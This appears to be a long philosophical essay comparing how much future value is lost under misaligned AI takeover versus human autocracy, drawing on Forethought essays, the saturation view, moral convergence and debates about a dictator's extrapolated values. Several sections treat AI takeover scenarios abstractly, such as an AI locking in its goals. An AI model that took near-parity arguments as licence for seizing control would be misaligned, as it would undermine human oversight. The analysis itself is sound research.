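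This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rank universes impartially, but it may worry other people less. A parent who wants her own children to do well doesn't usually think her aim is confused just because it ignores how other families are doing.

The last objection is that the view may favour extinction. If value has an upper limit but no lower limit, the worst futures can be far worse than the best ones are good. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrations, the worst feasible future scores −10,000. Even if humanity were otherwise certain to reach a best feasible future, a chance of about one in 10,000 of the worst one would cancel out that value, and human extinction would be better. They note that survival might still be better if aliens would otherwise settle our part of space and were more likely to fill it with misery.

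### The case for easygoing liberalism

People more often reach an easygoing view through what Moorhouse and MacAskill call "easygoing liberalism" than by choosing a value function. On this view, what matters is that people can live the lives they want, whatever exactly those are. Abundance and freedom are then enough for a mostly-great future, and common-sense utopia has both.

The strongest support for easygoing views comes from the gambles that define the scale. If no easygoing view is correct, we should prefer a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction to the certainty of many futures that sound wonderful. That looks wrong. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* offers a starker choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 10% chance of a truly best-case future and a 90% chance of extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their intuitions strongly favour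 common-sense utopia, although they end up thinking those intuitions are mistaken.

An easygoing liberal can say that this intuition should count as evidence. The scale rests on such judgements, so anyone who thinks common-sense utopia is better than a gamble with a 60% chance of the best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction already values that utopia above 0.6.

The intuition is also hard to explain as a reluctance to kill people who are alive now, because in the online summary extinction comes only after a few hundred years. It doesn't seem to depend on who takes the risk either. If nobody chose and nature determined which prospect we got, many people would presumably still hope for common-sense utopia. A linear view counts the empty galaxies as an enormous loss, but no one exists in them to miss out.

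The best reply is that people are bad at imagining large numbers. When researchers ask how much people would pay to help others, the answers often barely change with the number helped. Someone picturing 20 billion galaxies of flourishing probably pictures something not much bigger than common-sense utopia. This weakens the intuition about the gamble but probably doesn't remove it. The same difficulty should also make us less confident in any argument that depends on how good 20 billion galaxies would be.

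An easygoing liberal who accepts the scale still has to choose a function, and will probably end up with joint aggregation and a low limit on humanity's contribution. The three objections then apply. A view that values common-sense utopia highly is easygoing only if worlds like that utopia are also reasonably likely.

### The saturation view

Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) is MacAskill's draft of a new theory he developed with Christian Tarsney. It starts from the problem that, on linear views and many others, the best future is probably endless copies of whichever life yields the most wellbeing per unit of resources. MacAskill thinks a universe with a great variety of excellent lives would be better, even if each life were slightly less good. He points out that most of us, given an extremely long life, wouldn't choose to repeat our best moment for ever.

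On the saturation view, we can picture all possible kinds of experience as a landscape, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience lights up its own spot and a small area around it. Further experiences of the same kind add less and less light, and the brightness approaches a maximum but never reaches it. MacAskill calculates the total darkness from bad experiences separately, then subtracts it from the total light to get the value of a world.

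He illustrates this with a grid of nine kinds of experience, where an amount x of wellbeing in a cell gives it a brightness of x / (1 + x). Experiences also light up the neighbouring cells. A world with only one kind of good experience can light up at most six cells, so its value stays below 6 however many copies there are, while a world with all nine kinds can approach 9.

On this grid, a world of copies could get two thirds of the maximum, which would make it mostly-great. But MacAskill uses the grid only to show how the theory works. He thinks a realistic grid would need at least trillions of trillions of cells, with each experience lighting only a minute part of it. If each experience still reached only the cells next to it, a world of copies would get less than one part in 10²³ of the maximum.

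Variety among humans wouldn't be enough either. MacAskill writes in his responses to comments on *The Saturation View* that if the theory is roughly right, eutopia "really is a very narrow target". A future full of joyful and very different people descended from us might lack any alien or machine-like forms of life. If human-like experiences made up a hundredth of the landscape, that future could reach at most a hundredth of the maximum value. The missing variety might not appear by itself, because everyone might choose the same few wonderful lives even if they would all prefer a more varied universe.

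So the saturation view, at least as MacAskill presents it, is fussy because it requires an extraordinary range of good lives. A low limit with separate aggregation is fussy in a different way, because one star system of misery could cancel out half the value of everything else. On the saturation view it wouldn't, since it would affect very little of such a huge landscape.

This depends on how we draw the landscape, which MacAskill leaves to our moral judgements. A reader of Forethought's newsletter imagined one life that included friendship, love, art, scholarship and sport, and asked what would be so bad about copying it. If the landscape has only broad regions, such a life might cover most of the important ones, and then the target isn't very narrow. If every small difference counts, we risk collecting variations for their own sake. A commenter on a shorter post about *the saturation view*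 suggested that the number of distinct experiences might be unlimited, because computations can be arbitrarily complicated. Value might then keep adding up much as it does on a linear view, although MacAskill's formal version rules this out by giving the whole landscape a finite value.

Aliens matter here too, because if they have already lit up most of the landscape, we can add very little. MacAskill says it is hard to see how, in an infinite universe, we could light any part that nobody else had reached, but he suggests that our additions could still count for an infinitesimal amount.

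Another objection, from the philosopher Elliott Thornley, is that the theory favours moving from a universe of copies to a varied one, even though this makes some people worse off and benefits nobody. MacAskill replies that this objection would also rule out any value in art or nature apart from its effects on people. He is more worried about what the theory implies about suffering. If the badness of suffering also saturates, then in a world that already contains enough of it, one barely happy life could justify adding a great deal more. If it doesn't saturate, a tiny chance of enough suffering could outweigh a near-certain utopia. He considers this the strongest argument against the theory, but he still finds the theory the most plausible alternative he knows to total utilitarianism and similar views.

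The saturation view gives Moorhouse and MacAskill's position some support. MacAskill designed it partly to avoid fanaticism, and it puts an upper limit on value, but it still makes the target narrow. So someone who gives up linear views because they recommend strange gambles can't assume the replacement will be easygoing.

### Are most plausible views fussy?

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe easygoing views as a small share of the plausible ones. Their classification shows that an easygoing view is harder to construct than one might expect. Such a view needs a low limit on value, usually one on humanity's own contribution, and a forgiving way of weighing bads against goods.

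No one has a way to measure how many views of each type exist. The classification has one category for easygoing views and several for fussy ones, but we could easily change those numbers by dividing the categories differently. Joint aggregation alone covers every possible low limit, every curve that flattens out, and variants such as Ng's. The classification also doesn't show how many people hold each view. If most people would turn down the 60–40 gamble, easygoing views could be the most common, but Moorhouse and MacAskill cite no survey on whether they would.

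Much therefore depends on which views count as "plausible", and the objections also apply to some fussy views. Stochastic dominance counts against any view that limits humanity's own contribution, including views with separate aggregation, which Moorhouse and MacAskill classify as fussy. The worry about extinction is worse for separate aggregation if there is no lower limit on bads. If goods are capped at 1 and each miserable star system counts as −1, a civilisation of 10,000 star systems that was 99% wonderful and 1% miserable would score about −99. Under joint aggregation, the same civilisation would score close to 1. Linear views avoid both problems only by accepting fanaticism, which many people find at least as hard to believe as scale tipping.

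The claim that most plausible views are fussy therefore rests on a judgement about which strange implications are easiest to accept, and the classification doesn't settle that judgement. There is good support for calling linear views fussy, given a fat tail, and for calling many views that limit the value of a well-populated universe fussy too. A view that combines a low limit on humanity's own contribution with joint aggregation remains a serious rival, because its problems aren't obviously worse than those of the other views.

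## How does each kind of view change the ratio between the two losses?

Let A be the value left under AI takeover and H the value left under human autocracy, on the scale where extinction is 0 and a best feasible future is 1. AI takeover loses 1 − A and human autocracy loses 1 − H, so

loss ratio = (1 − A) / (1 − H).

We can also compare what each outcome keeps:

retained-value ratio = H / A.

Each outcome could lead to many different futures, so A and H are averages over those futures, weighted by probability. The values of A and H below illustrate how the ratios behave and aren't estimates of what would happen.

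If the loss ratio is 5, cutting the chance of AI takeover by one percentage point is worth as much as cutting the chance of human autocracy by five points. This makes the very generous assumption that avoiding either one leads to a best feasible future.

A retained-value ratio of 10, by contrast, means that a guaranteed AI takeover is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of human autocracy and a 90% chance of extinction.

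### When both futures score close to zero

On a fussy view, A might be 0.0001 and H might be 0.001. The loss ratio is then 0.9999 / 0.999, or about 1.0009, even though human autocracy keeps ten times as much value as AI takeover. The arithmetic behind near-parity is correct for any two small positive values. If A and H are both between 0 and 0.01, the loss ratio is between 0.99 and about 1.01, whether H is twice A or a million times A.

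Someone with a fussy view can still have reason to prefer autocracy to AI takeover, because the two losses are similar only as shares of an enormous total. The outcomes differ by 0.0009 of the value of a best feasible future. On a linear view, with 20 billion galaxies within reach, that difference is worth as much as an ideal society spread over 18 million galaxies. By the gamble test, even an 89% risk of extinction, with autocracy otherwise, would be better than certain AI takeover.

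Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, explores a line of thought that comes close to near-parity. Two sets of values can agree in all the familiar cases but disagree about the outcome a very powerful mind would find if it searched a much larger space of possibilities for whatever best satisfies one of them. People who worry about AI often argue that a slightly wrong goal would therefore fill the universe with something as worthless as paperclips. Carlsmith points out that this argument isn't restricted to AI. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect bliss might be "paperclippers" relative to each other. Taken to the limit, the argument implies that nobody could trust anyone else with the future, or even themselves after reading a book that changed their mind.

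Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion and thinks that a great many humans would do much better than paperclips. That is compatible with a loss ratio close to 1, because a future worth 0.001 is also much better than one worth nothing. But he also expects many of these humans to make the future a nice place to live, and on an easygoing view that might be most of what matters.

How low H falls depends on how much better the best uses of resources are than other good ones. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), another Forethought essay, defines a precise hypothesis about this called "extremity of the best". Among the uses of resources that future civilisations are likely to make, some have positive value but are not near-best. The hypothesis is that these produce, on average, less than a thousandth of the value that near-best uses produce.

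If so, a ruler who filled every galaxy with ordinary good things would keep less than 0.001 of the achievable value. If ordinary good things were a tenth as good as the best ones, he would keep 0.1, and a worthless AI future would lose 1.11 times as much value as his rule. If they were half as good, it would lose twice as much.

The essay takes no position on the hypothesis. Some of the evidence against it comes from the psychology of perception. The felt brightness of a light or loudness of a sound grows roughly with the logarithm of its physical intensity. Some evidence suggests that pleasure works this way too, which would make extreme pleasures rarer. But the logarithmic relationship might hold only within one kind of experience. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, while either is vastly better than eating ice cream.

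*Beyond Existential Risk* also compares a guarantee of ten years that are all as good as the best moments of your life with a gamble. The gamble gives a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9% chance of ten years that are neither good nor bad. If the best possible experience is more than a thousand times as good as the best moments people have now, the gamble is better. Intuitively, the guarantee is better, or it's at least unclear which is better. This intuition is weak evidence, since nobody knows what the best possible experience would be like, but it means that a value of H as low as 0.001 needs its own argument.

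A ruler need not be bad at everything to end up almost level with an AI. Suppose that value is the product of five factors, as in Moorhouse and MacAskill's model. The ruler scores 0.9 for happiness, knowledge, beauty and variety, but only 0.03 for how he treats digital minds. His future is worth

0.9⁴ × 0.03 ≈ 0.02.

An AI that scores 0.03 on all five factors keeps about 0.00000002 of the possible value. The ruler keeps 810,000 times as much, but the loss ratio is only 1.02.

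If the ruler corrected his one mistake and scored 0.9 on everything, his future would be worth 0.59 and the loss ratio would rise to 2.4. If value were the average of the five scores instead of their product, his future would be worth 0.73 even with the mistake, the AI's would be worth 0.03, and the ratio would be 3.5. So the two losses are nearly equal in this example because value is the product of the scores.

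In these figures, a future with a perfect score on every factor has a value of 1. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's model, a future at the 99.99th percentile has a product of about 0.64. If we instead assign a value of 1 to that 99.99th-percentile future, the original ratio rises only from 1.02 to 1.03, but the ratio for the ruler who corrects his mistake rises from 2.4 to about 13.

### When ordinary good futures score highly

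On an easygoing view, H might be 0.8 and A might be 0, which gives a loss ratio of 5. In Forethought's illustration, common-sense utopia scores 0.8 on a view with an upper limit, so to reach that score the ruler would have to give his subjects a similar life, with abundance, peace and freedom in almost everything except politics. Many easygoing liberals would say that people who can never remove their ruler aren't living the lives they want. If this objection lowered H to 0.4, the ratio would be about 1.7.

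The ratio depends just as much on the value of A. MacAskill's introduction to Forethought's series groups misaligned AI takeover with extinction as an outcome of roughly zero value. That assumption is harder to defend on an easygoing view, because an AI could use nearly all the universe for purposes that mean nothing to us and still leave people on Earth with rich, happy lives. If that gave A a value of 0.7 and H stayed at 0.8, the loss ratio would fall to 1.5.

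For A to reach 0.7, people would presumably need to run their own affairs and have plenty of room to do it. Survival alone wouldn't be enough. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a future in which an AI keeps humans around much as we have conserved giant pandas, and treats that future as close to worthless.

*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) points out that even an AI with no feelings that replaced humanity might create large numbers of beings whose lives went very well. An easygoing view that values those beings as much as humans could give that future a high score. An easygoing view that values only humans would score it at zero, and the loss ratio would return to 5.

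Small differences in value produce large loss ratios near the top of the scale. If A is 0.9 and H is 0.95, the loss ratio is 2. If A is 0.4 and H is 0.45, the gap is the same size but the ratio is only 1.09. Someone with a very easygoing view could therefore believe that AI takeover loses twice as much as human autocracy and that both futures would be excellent.

### Futures worse than extinction

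If a cruel ruler makes H equal to −0.5 and AI takeover leaves nothing of value (A = 0), the loss ratio is 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67, so human autocracy is the greater loss. H could be negative because some humans want others to suffer. Tom Davidson suggests in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that a human who seized power would be more likely than an AI to act from sadism or revenge.

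A narrow target doesn't rule this out, because it limits how much good a careless ruler is likely to achieve but not how bad his rule could be. For the two losses to be nearly equal, A and H must both be close to 0, not just far below 1.

On some views, even a very small chance of a terrible future matters. In the fussy example, A is 0.0001 and H is 0.001. If the worst feasible future scores −10,000, adding a one-in-10,000 chance that the ruler brings it about lowers H to about −1 and the loss ratio to 0.5. On a linear view that treats goods and bads symmetrically, the worst future might score only −1, and the same chance would make almost no difference.

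If badness has no lower limit, the worst futures may be bad enough to swamp everything else. The loss ratio then approaches a much simpler one:

chance of such a future under AI takeover / chance of such a future under human autocracy.

If a human ruler were ten times as likely as an AI to create a hell of this kind, the loss ratio would be close to 0.1, no matter how well either would otherwise do.

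Fussy views can therefore disagree with each other about the comparison as much as they disagree with easygoing ones. Imagine that a ruler's civilisation spreads to 10,000 star systems, 99% of it wonderful and 1% miserable, while an AI leaves a lifeless universe with a value of 0. With the value functions from the classification of views above, the results are:

| View | Value under autocracy (H) | Loss ratio |
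|---|---|---|
| Linear | about 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.00 |
| Low limit, goods and bads separate, bads also limited | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| Low limit, goods and bads separate, no limit on bads | about −99 | 0.01 |
| Low limit, goods and bads joint | 0.9999 | about 9,800 |

Every row compares the same two futures. If the disvalue of bads has no limit, the lifeless universe is far better than the ruler's civilisation. Under joint aggregation, however, the lifeless universe loses thousands of times as much value as the ruler's civilisation does.

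### Aiming at the target

A ruler or an AI that aimed at a narrow target might still hit it. *Beyond Existential Risk* says the value of a permanent dictatorship could be anywhere from maximally bad to maximally good, depending on what the dictator wanted. Moorhouse and MacAskill report in an essay for Forethought that a surprising number of their draft readers thought even a global dictatorship might have a good chance of ending well. On this view, the dictator would work out what makes a future valuable, come to care about it, and mostly succeed in creating it.

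Suppose a ruler has a 40% chance of reaching a best feasible future, an AI has a 10% chance, and anything else is worth 0. Then H is 0.4, A is 0.1, and the loss ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. If those chances are fixed, the ratio is the same however narrow the target is.

But the ruler's chance has to be fairly high before the two losses stop being nearly equal. Even if an AI had no chance, the ruler would need a one-in-eleven chance to bring the ratio up to 1.1, and an even chance to bring it up to 2. If the ruler's chance were 5% and the AI's were 1%, the ratio would be only 1.04, even though the ruler would be five times as likely to succeed. Each one's chance of success depends largely on whether different minds would come to share the same values on reflection.

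A ruler might also reach 0.4 without luck, by spending 40% of his resources on the best possible things and the rest on monuments to himself. On a linear view, that future is worth at least 0.4. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses the fact that resources can be divided to argue against "Dichotomy", the idea that nearly all futures are either extremely good or close to worthless. Near-parity relies on a similar idea, because it assumes that both kinds of takeover lead to nearly worthless futures. A ruler with a weak but genuine wish to do good could easily produce a future between the two extremes.

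On an easygoing view with a low limit on value, the same split would be worth much more than 0.4. Perfect use of 40% of the reachable universe would bring H very close to 1, and the loss ratio could then be enormous, unless the ruler used the rest to create a great deal of suffering.

### What would have happened otherwise?

Preventing a takeover doesn't guarantee a best feasible future. We would get whatever was going to happen instead, which might be far from the best. If R is the value of that realistic alternative, we can compare the losses using

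(R − A) / (R − H).

In his Forethought essay with Moorhouse, MacAskill estimates that the future, if humanity survives, will be worth 5–10% of a best feasible one. If R is 0.08, A is 0.001 and H is 0.04, AI takeover loses 0.079 and autocracy loses 0.04, so the ratio is about 2. If the losses are instead measured from the best feasible future, the ratio is 1.04.

The table below makes the same comparison for several pairs of values.

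| A | H | Loss ratio against the best feasible future | Loss ratio against an alternative worth 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 1.0009 | 1.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 1.01 | 1.10 |
| 0.001 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2.0 |
| 0.001 | 0.07 | 1.07 | 7.9 |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0.67 | 0.14 |

Measuring losses against the realistic alternative instead of a best feasible future changes the ratio little when autocracy keeps only a tiny part of that alternative's value, as in the top row, but a lot when it keeps around half or more. It also makes a cruel ruler look much worse relative to AI takeover, because the alternative that takeover destroys is worth so much less than a best feasible future.

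The choice of yardstick resembles a disagreement about how to define an existential catastrophe. Many definitions refer to the destruction of humanity's potential. *Existential risk and existential hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) proposed using expected value instead, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probability. Greaves also favours expected value, and gives the example of a worldwide dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown. If "potential" means the value of the best future still possible, the dictatorship hasn't reduced it, since humanity might still escape and flourish, but it would be very strange to say that nothing catastrophic had happened.

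Suppose the alternative to this dictatorship was worth 0.08, the dictatorship is worth 0.001 if it lasts, and overthrowing it would restore the full 0.08. The dictatorship's expected value is then about 0.002, so it has destroyed 98% of the value we could have expected.

Greaves suggests that an existential catastrophe might be an event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value, and mentions 90% and 50% as reasonable thresholds. If R is 0.08, an AI takeover worth 0.001 destroys almost 99% of that value and an autocracy worth 0.04 destroys 50%. With the 90% threshold, the AI takeover would be an existential catastrophe and the autocracy would not. If the losses are instead measured against the best feasible future, both exceed 95%, so both outcomes would meet the 90% threshold.

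Measuring both losses against the realistic alternative doesn't always make them very different. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about the argument in *Beyond Existential Risk*, suggested that most of the ways we could predictably lock in a worse future might leave it less than a tenth as good as it would have been. If that were true of human autocracy, and AI takeover left nothing, the loss ratio would be between 1 and 1.11. The two losses would again be nearly equal, however far the alternative falls short of the best future.

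MacAskill's 5–10% figure covers all the futures in which humanity survives, and some of those are presumably autocracies. To measure how much value is lost under autocracy, we should leave the autocracies out of the average we compare it with. If a tenth of the futures in which humanity survives were autocracies worth 0.04 and the overall average was 0.08, the others would average about 0.084, and the ratio would be 1.9 instead of 2. This correction is small, but it would be larger if autocracy were more common.

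The estimates also have to be consistent with each other. If a ruler had a 40% chance of reaching the best feasible future and an AI had a 10% chance, either takeover would be better than an alternative worth 0.08. But someone that optimistic about a lone dictator should probably be more optimistic about a free society, since it could also work out what is valuable. If R were 0.5, AI takeover would lose 0.4 and autocracy would lose 0.1, so the ratio would be 4.

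Comparing each takeover with the realistic alternative is a better way to decide which one to prevent, because it measures what prevention would achieve. Comparing each with the best feasible future measures how far it falls short of what was possible. Showing that both takeovers fall short by more than 95% doesn't show that preventing them is equally important. If the only choice is between the two takeovers, the baseline doesn't matter, because the difference between them is H − A either way.

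### What a small fraction can contain

Moorhouse warns against picturing a future with a tiny score as barren, which is especially important here. Common-sense utopia scored 0.0001 in the illustration of an unlimited view. Suppose that a generous ruler created something almost as good, with the same score, and that an AI killed everyone and left nothing of value behind. The loss ratio would be 1 / 0.9999, or about 1.0001. The ruler's future would have a hundred billion happy people in it at any one time, but as shares of the best feasible future, the two losses would differ by only one part in ten thousand.

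## Would a human ruler be likelier than an AI to aim at the target?

To aim at the best feasible future, a ruler would have to work out what makes a future good and then want that more than other things. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask how often people would do both. They look for a desire to do whatever is best, even if it turns out to be something unexpected. Someone who helps the poor, and would keep doing exactly that after learning that something else was better, doesn't have this motive. She may do a great deal of good, but if the target is narrow, a ruler like her would hit it only by luck, because the ruler's present idea of a good future is very unlikely to be the best one.

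### Three possibilities

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe three ways things might turn out if minds could reflect and nothing stopped them from acting on their conclusions:

- No convergence: almost no beings that start with different preferences end up with the same values.
- Human-only convergence: humans generally end up agreeing with each other, but AIs and aliens generally don't end up agreeing with humans.
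- Broad convergence: a fairly high fraction of humans, AIs and aliens all reach the same view.

A human ruler would have a large advantage over an AI if humans would converge on the target and AIs would not. Many people assume this, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think a narrow target makes it less plausible. Human nature would have to lead people with different upbringings and beliefs to the same tiny region among all possible futures, and our shared preferences seem far too vague for that. They compare it to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. If humans did all converge, the most likely explanation would be something about the world rather than about humans, such as the arguments for the correct view being much stronger than those for any other. In that case, an AI could follow those arguments too.

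Suppose two people reflect for a long time and both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible. They now agree far more than most pairs of people do, but they might still want very different futures, because they could disagree about which experiences are best, including kinds nobody has had, and about what sort of brain or computer produces them using the fewest resources. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that satisfying a terrible thirst, solving an intellectual problem and knowing that your child is happy share no distinctive quality, so "pleasure" may not single out one thing to maximise. If value per unit of resources has a fat tail, each might think the other's universe was worth only a small fraction of their own.

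One reply is that reflection might lead everyone to the most attractive mental states, since everyone is drawn towards some states and away from others. In the notes to the Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that people already value some experiences that don't attract them in this way, such as those that take them out of their comfort zone. MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt the reply that people might come to want other people's preferences satisfied, because reflection could change everyone enormously. They compare someone who counts on this to a six-year-old who is sure that she and a classmate will be best friends forever.

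These answers are good reasons not to be confident in human-only convergence. But they count mainly against a human ruler hitting the target exactly, and such a ruler might still come closer to it than an AI would. How much that would help depends on how much of the best feasible future's value a near miss would preserve.

### With and without moral facts

Moral realists think there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone believes or wants. If they are right, minds that reason well have the same truths to discover, so they are more likely to end up with the same moral beliefs. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that the correct view would strike most people as strange, even alien, and might require them to do things they don't want to do.

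A ruler could then fail in two ways. "Internalists" hold that believing something is wrong necessarily gives you some motivation to avoid it. If they are right, a ruler who suspected that the truth would make him give up his palaces might prefer not to find out. "Externalists" deny this necessary connection, so on their view he could learn the truth and not care. People respond in both ways to arguments that they ought to give more to charity. Some avoid the arguments, and others accept them and still don't give.

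If there are no such truths, morality is likely to be closer to what people already want, but different people are less likely to agree. On the simplest version of this view, one future is better for you than another exactly when you prefer it. People alive today have conflicting preferences, so future people can't come to share them all. On a more sophisticated version, the better future is the one you would prefer after ideal reflection, but people could choose different ways to reflect. They might disagree about which inconsistencies in their values to resolve, how much weight to give their intuitions against a simple theory, and how far to move from their starting point. An ideal method that was correct for everyone would solve this, but it is hard to see why someone who rejects moral facts should accept that there is one.

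People who agree about the value of health, wealth and freedom may still have different ultimate aims, because these goods are useful for almost any aim. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that social pressure makes people's values look more alike than they are. For example, in 1890, under intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation that its members should give up polygamy, which most Mormons now disapprove of. A ruler with total power would face no such pressure and could pursue his ultimate aims directly, so present agreement is an especially poor guide to what he would do.

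People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who start in the same spot and walk ten metres must still be close together, but after a hundred miles they may not be. The Forethought essay gives a simple model in which each person's views wander at random. The expected distance between two people's views grows with the square root of time, so four times as much reflection would double it. The model shows why present agreement might not last, but it assumes that reflection is a random walk. If good arguments pull everyone in the same direction, the distance could shrink.

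### How this leads to near-parity

If human-only convergence is unlikely, we can infer from MacAskill and Moorhouse's three scenarios that being human would do little to improve a ruler's chance of hitting the target. They don't use the scenarios to compare AI takeover with human autocracy themselves. A human ruler and an AI would both almost certainly miss the target if there is no convergence, and both would have some chance of hitting it if convergence is broad. This is the strongest argument for near-parity between the two, because it allows for the possibility that whoever takes control will deliberately look for the best future.

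Here is how the loss ratio changes with the probability of each scenario, using made-up numbers. The ruler has a 40% chance of reaching a best feasible future if humans converge, whether or not AIs do. The AI has a chance only under broad convergence, and any future that misses the target is worth 0.

| Chance of no / human-only / broad convergence | AI's chance of success under broad convergence | H | A | Loss ratio |
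|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% / 10% / 45% | 40% | 0.22 | 0.18 | 1.05 |
| 25% / 50% / 25% | 40% | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.29 |
| 45% / 10% / 45% | 10% | 0.22 | 0.045 | 1.22 |

In the top row the two losses are nearly equal, at only about 80% of the achievable value, because the human and the AI have similar chances of success. The original hypothesis, that both outcomes lose nearly everything, is true only if broad convergence is also unlikely, or if those who converge usually don't act on their conclusions.

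The inference is weakest in the bottom row. Broad convergence requires only that a fairly high fraction of AIs would reach the correct view in good conditions, and the AI that takes over might not be one of them. It might lock in its original goals instead of reflecting on them. One reason MacAskill and Moorhouse give for expecting broad convergence is that the goodness of an experience might be part of the experience itself, so that having it inclines you to believe it is good. If so, an AI without experiences would lack evidence that every human ruler has. Humans would then have an advantage because they are conscious, even if their shared preferences were very vague.

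An AI might also have advantages, such as being better at moral reasoning and having no desire for personal luxury. Which of these considerations matters most depends on the character of the people who seize power and the values that AI training instils.

### Could a dictator reflect his way to a great future?

A ruler with obedient, superintelligent AI would have far better advice than any past dictator. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine one person running billions of simulations of their own reflection, each lasting millions of years. The ruler would also be so rich that he might soon satisfy his selfish desires. Each extra palace would add less to his life, but he might value a second flourishing galaxy as much as the first. He could then devote almost all his resources to doing good, even if his wish to do so were weak.

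The behaviour of the very rich gives this argument little support. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield about $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. This somewhat understates their generosity, because they reinvest most of their income, and their gifts may be 20–50% of what they actually spend. But selfish desires needn't run out either. A ruler might value having twice as many shrines to himself, or blissful copies of himself, about twice as much.

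He might also ignore the advice. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to act on it rather than whether it is mistaken. Most people would still buy their partner a birthday present even if they learned that, after countless years of reflection, they would stop giving their partner's interests special weight. Even if the ruler listened, he might not be able to follow the arguments. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

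Oliver Habryka is more optimistic in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026). CEV, or "coherent extrapolated volition", is Yudkowsky's idea of, roughly, what people would want if they knew all the relevant facts, could think much better, and had time to reflect. As one commenter pointed out, "coherent" refers mainly to combining many people's wishes, so "extrapolated volition" would be more exact for Putin. Habryka imagines a Putin who has everything he wants, faces no threat to his power, and can make himself wiser and learn any fact he likes.

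Habryka's best guess is that the vast majority of humans, including those we call bad, would want a world full of flourishing beings who were happy in recognisably human ways. He argues that much of what dictators do is a way of keeping power, and a ruler with nothing to fear could stop. Putin has friends, and probably people he loves and a sense of beauty much like other people's. Habryka thinks most animals and most AI systems, given the same chance, would end up with values very far from ours, though he allows that humans might also diverge radically from each other.

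Habryka also doubts that such a ruler would create suffering on a vast scale. He says suffering is unlikely as a by-product, because the ideal cow for producing meat would be a mass of growing cells with no mind. Hatred could lead a ruler to torture an enemy on Earth forever, but he thinks very few people would go on to fill galaxies with copies of that enemy to torture.

Some replies to Habryka's post were much darker. Thane Ruthenis thought that a taste for cruelty might survive reflection, for example in someone whose idea of a just world includes a hell with people in it. Ruthenis considered Putin in control of advanced AI worse than extinction. Ruthenis also described a merely selfish ruler, who might store most of the universe's resources to prolong his own life and keep a small court that lives and dies at his whim, with about as much terror as happiness. Habryka answered that most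 people want children who will have children of their own, and that this alone would eventually fill the cosmos.

Another commenter noticed that Habryka treats cruelty and kindness differently. Habryka argues that a ruler who wanted admirers or defeated enemies would probably create simplified beings who couldn't really suffer, because the ruler wouldn't care about the full depth of their inner lives. But a ruler might care just as little about the depth of other people's happiness, and fill the galaxies with beings who only seemed happy. This is a good objection, and it would bring the value of the ruler's future closer to 0, the value of a lifeless universe run by an AI.

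Zach Stein-Perlman questioned whether Putin would reflect at all, since people dislike changing their minds and may not listen to advice that implies they are bad. Habryka replied that Putin understands the value of intelligence and could take centuries to improve himself. He would have to work to stay the same for that long. But another reader pointed out that Putin could become much cleverer without questioning his values, and might decide to lock them in. That seems right, because a clever person who wants something has a reason to make sure he keeps wanting it.

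The result might also depend on the order in which a ruler learned things and changed himself. *many individual cevs are probably quite bad* (2026), a response to Habryka, uses the example of Hitler. If he first came to understand economics, sociology and psychology perfectly, he might realise that Jews hadn't caused the things he blamed on them. But if he first gained control over his own mind, he might make his hatred permanent, and no later discovery could remove it. One commenter objected that extrapolation should take every possible order into account. That may be the correct way to define extrapolation, but a real ruler would go through these changes in only one order.

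The same post estimates that between 5% and 50% of people would go on hurting others for no strategic reason, even after gaining complete security and godlike powers. Commenters guessed lower. One thought that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy, and another that fewer than 5% would want suffering on a large scale after reflecting. None of them had data on how people behave after that much reflection, because nobody has done it.

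Even the low guesses matter on a fussy view. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the ruler creates a future worth −1. Otherwise, he creates one full of happy, human-like people, worth 0.001 on a fussy view and 0.8 on an easygoing one. If AI takeover leaves nothing of value, the loss ratios are:

| View | Value under autocracy (H) | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Fussy | 0.95 × 0.001 − 0.05 ≈ −0.05 | 0.95 |
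| Easygoing | 0.95 × 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.71 | 3.4 |

If the fussy view is linear, a future worth −1 would require cruelty on an enormous scale, which Habryka thinks is rare. One tortured enemy on Earth would make almost no difference to a linear total. On a view with a low limit that counts goods and bads separately, a single planet of victims could cancel out much of the value of everything else. Habryka's argument about scale is therefore much more reassuring on the linear view than on this one.

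Habryka concludes that a future shaped by Putin would be far better than an empty universe or one with inhuman values. Carlsmith makes a similar claim about a great many humans. Both claims are compatible with a loss ratio close to 1 on a fussy view.

### What a single ruler removes

If the target is narrow, MacAskill and Moorhouse think the most likely way to reach a mostly-great future requires only a minority with the right view to aim at it. That minority could use "moral trade", an exchange in which parties with different values each get more of what they think good. The minority might be as small as one person in a million, or about 8,000 people today.

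In the main example, most people think common-sense utopia is about as good as things can get, while a few are total utilitarians. The majority takes the Milky Way, the utilitarians take all the other galaxies, and both groups get nearly everything they hoped for. Groups can also share the same resources. If one group cares only about bliss and another only about wisdom, they could create beings who are both very blissful and very wise.

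Human autocracy removes most of these opportunities. When only a few people hold power, it is less likely that any of them has the right view, and people who have it but lack power have nothing to bargain with. AI takeover removes the same opportunities, so under either outcome nearly everything depends on what the human or AI in charge values.

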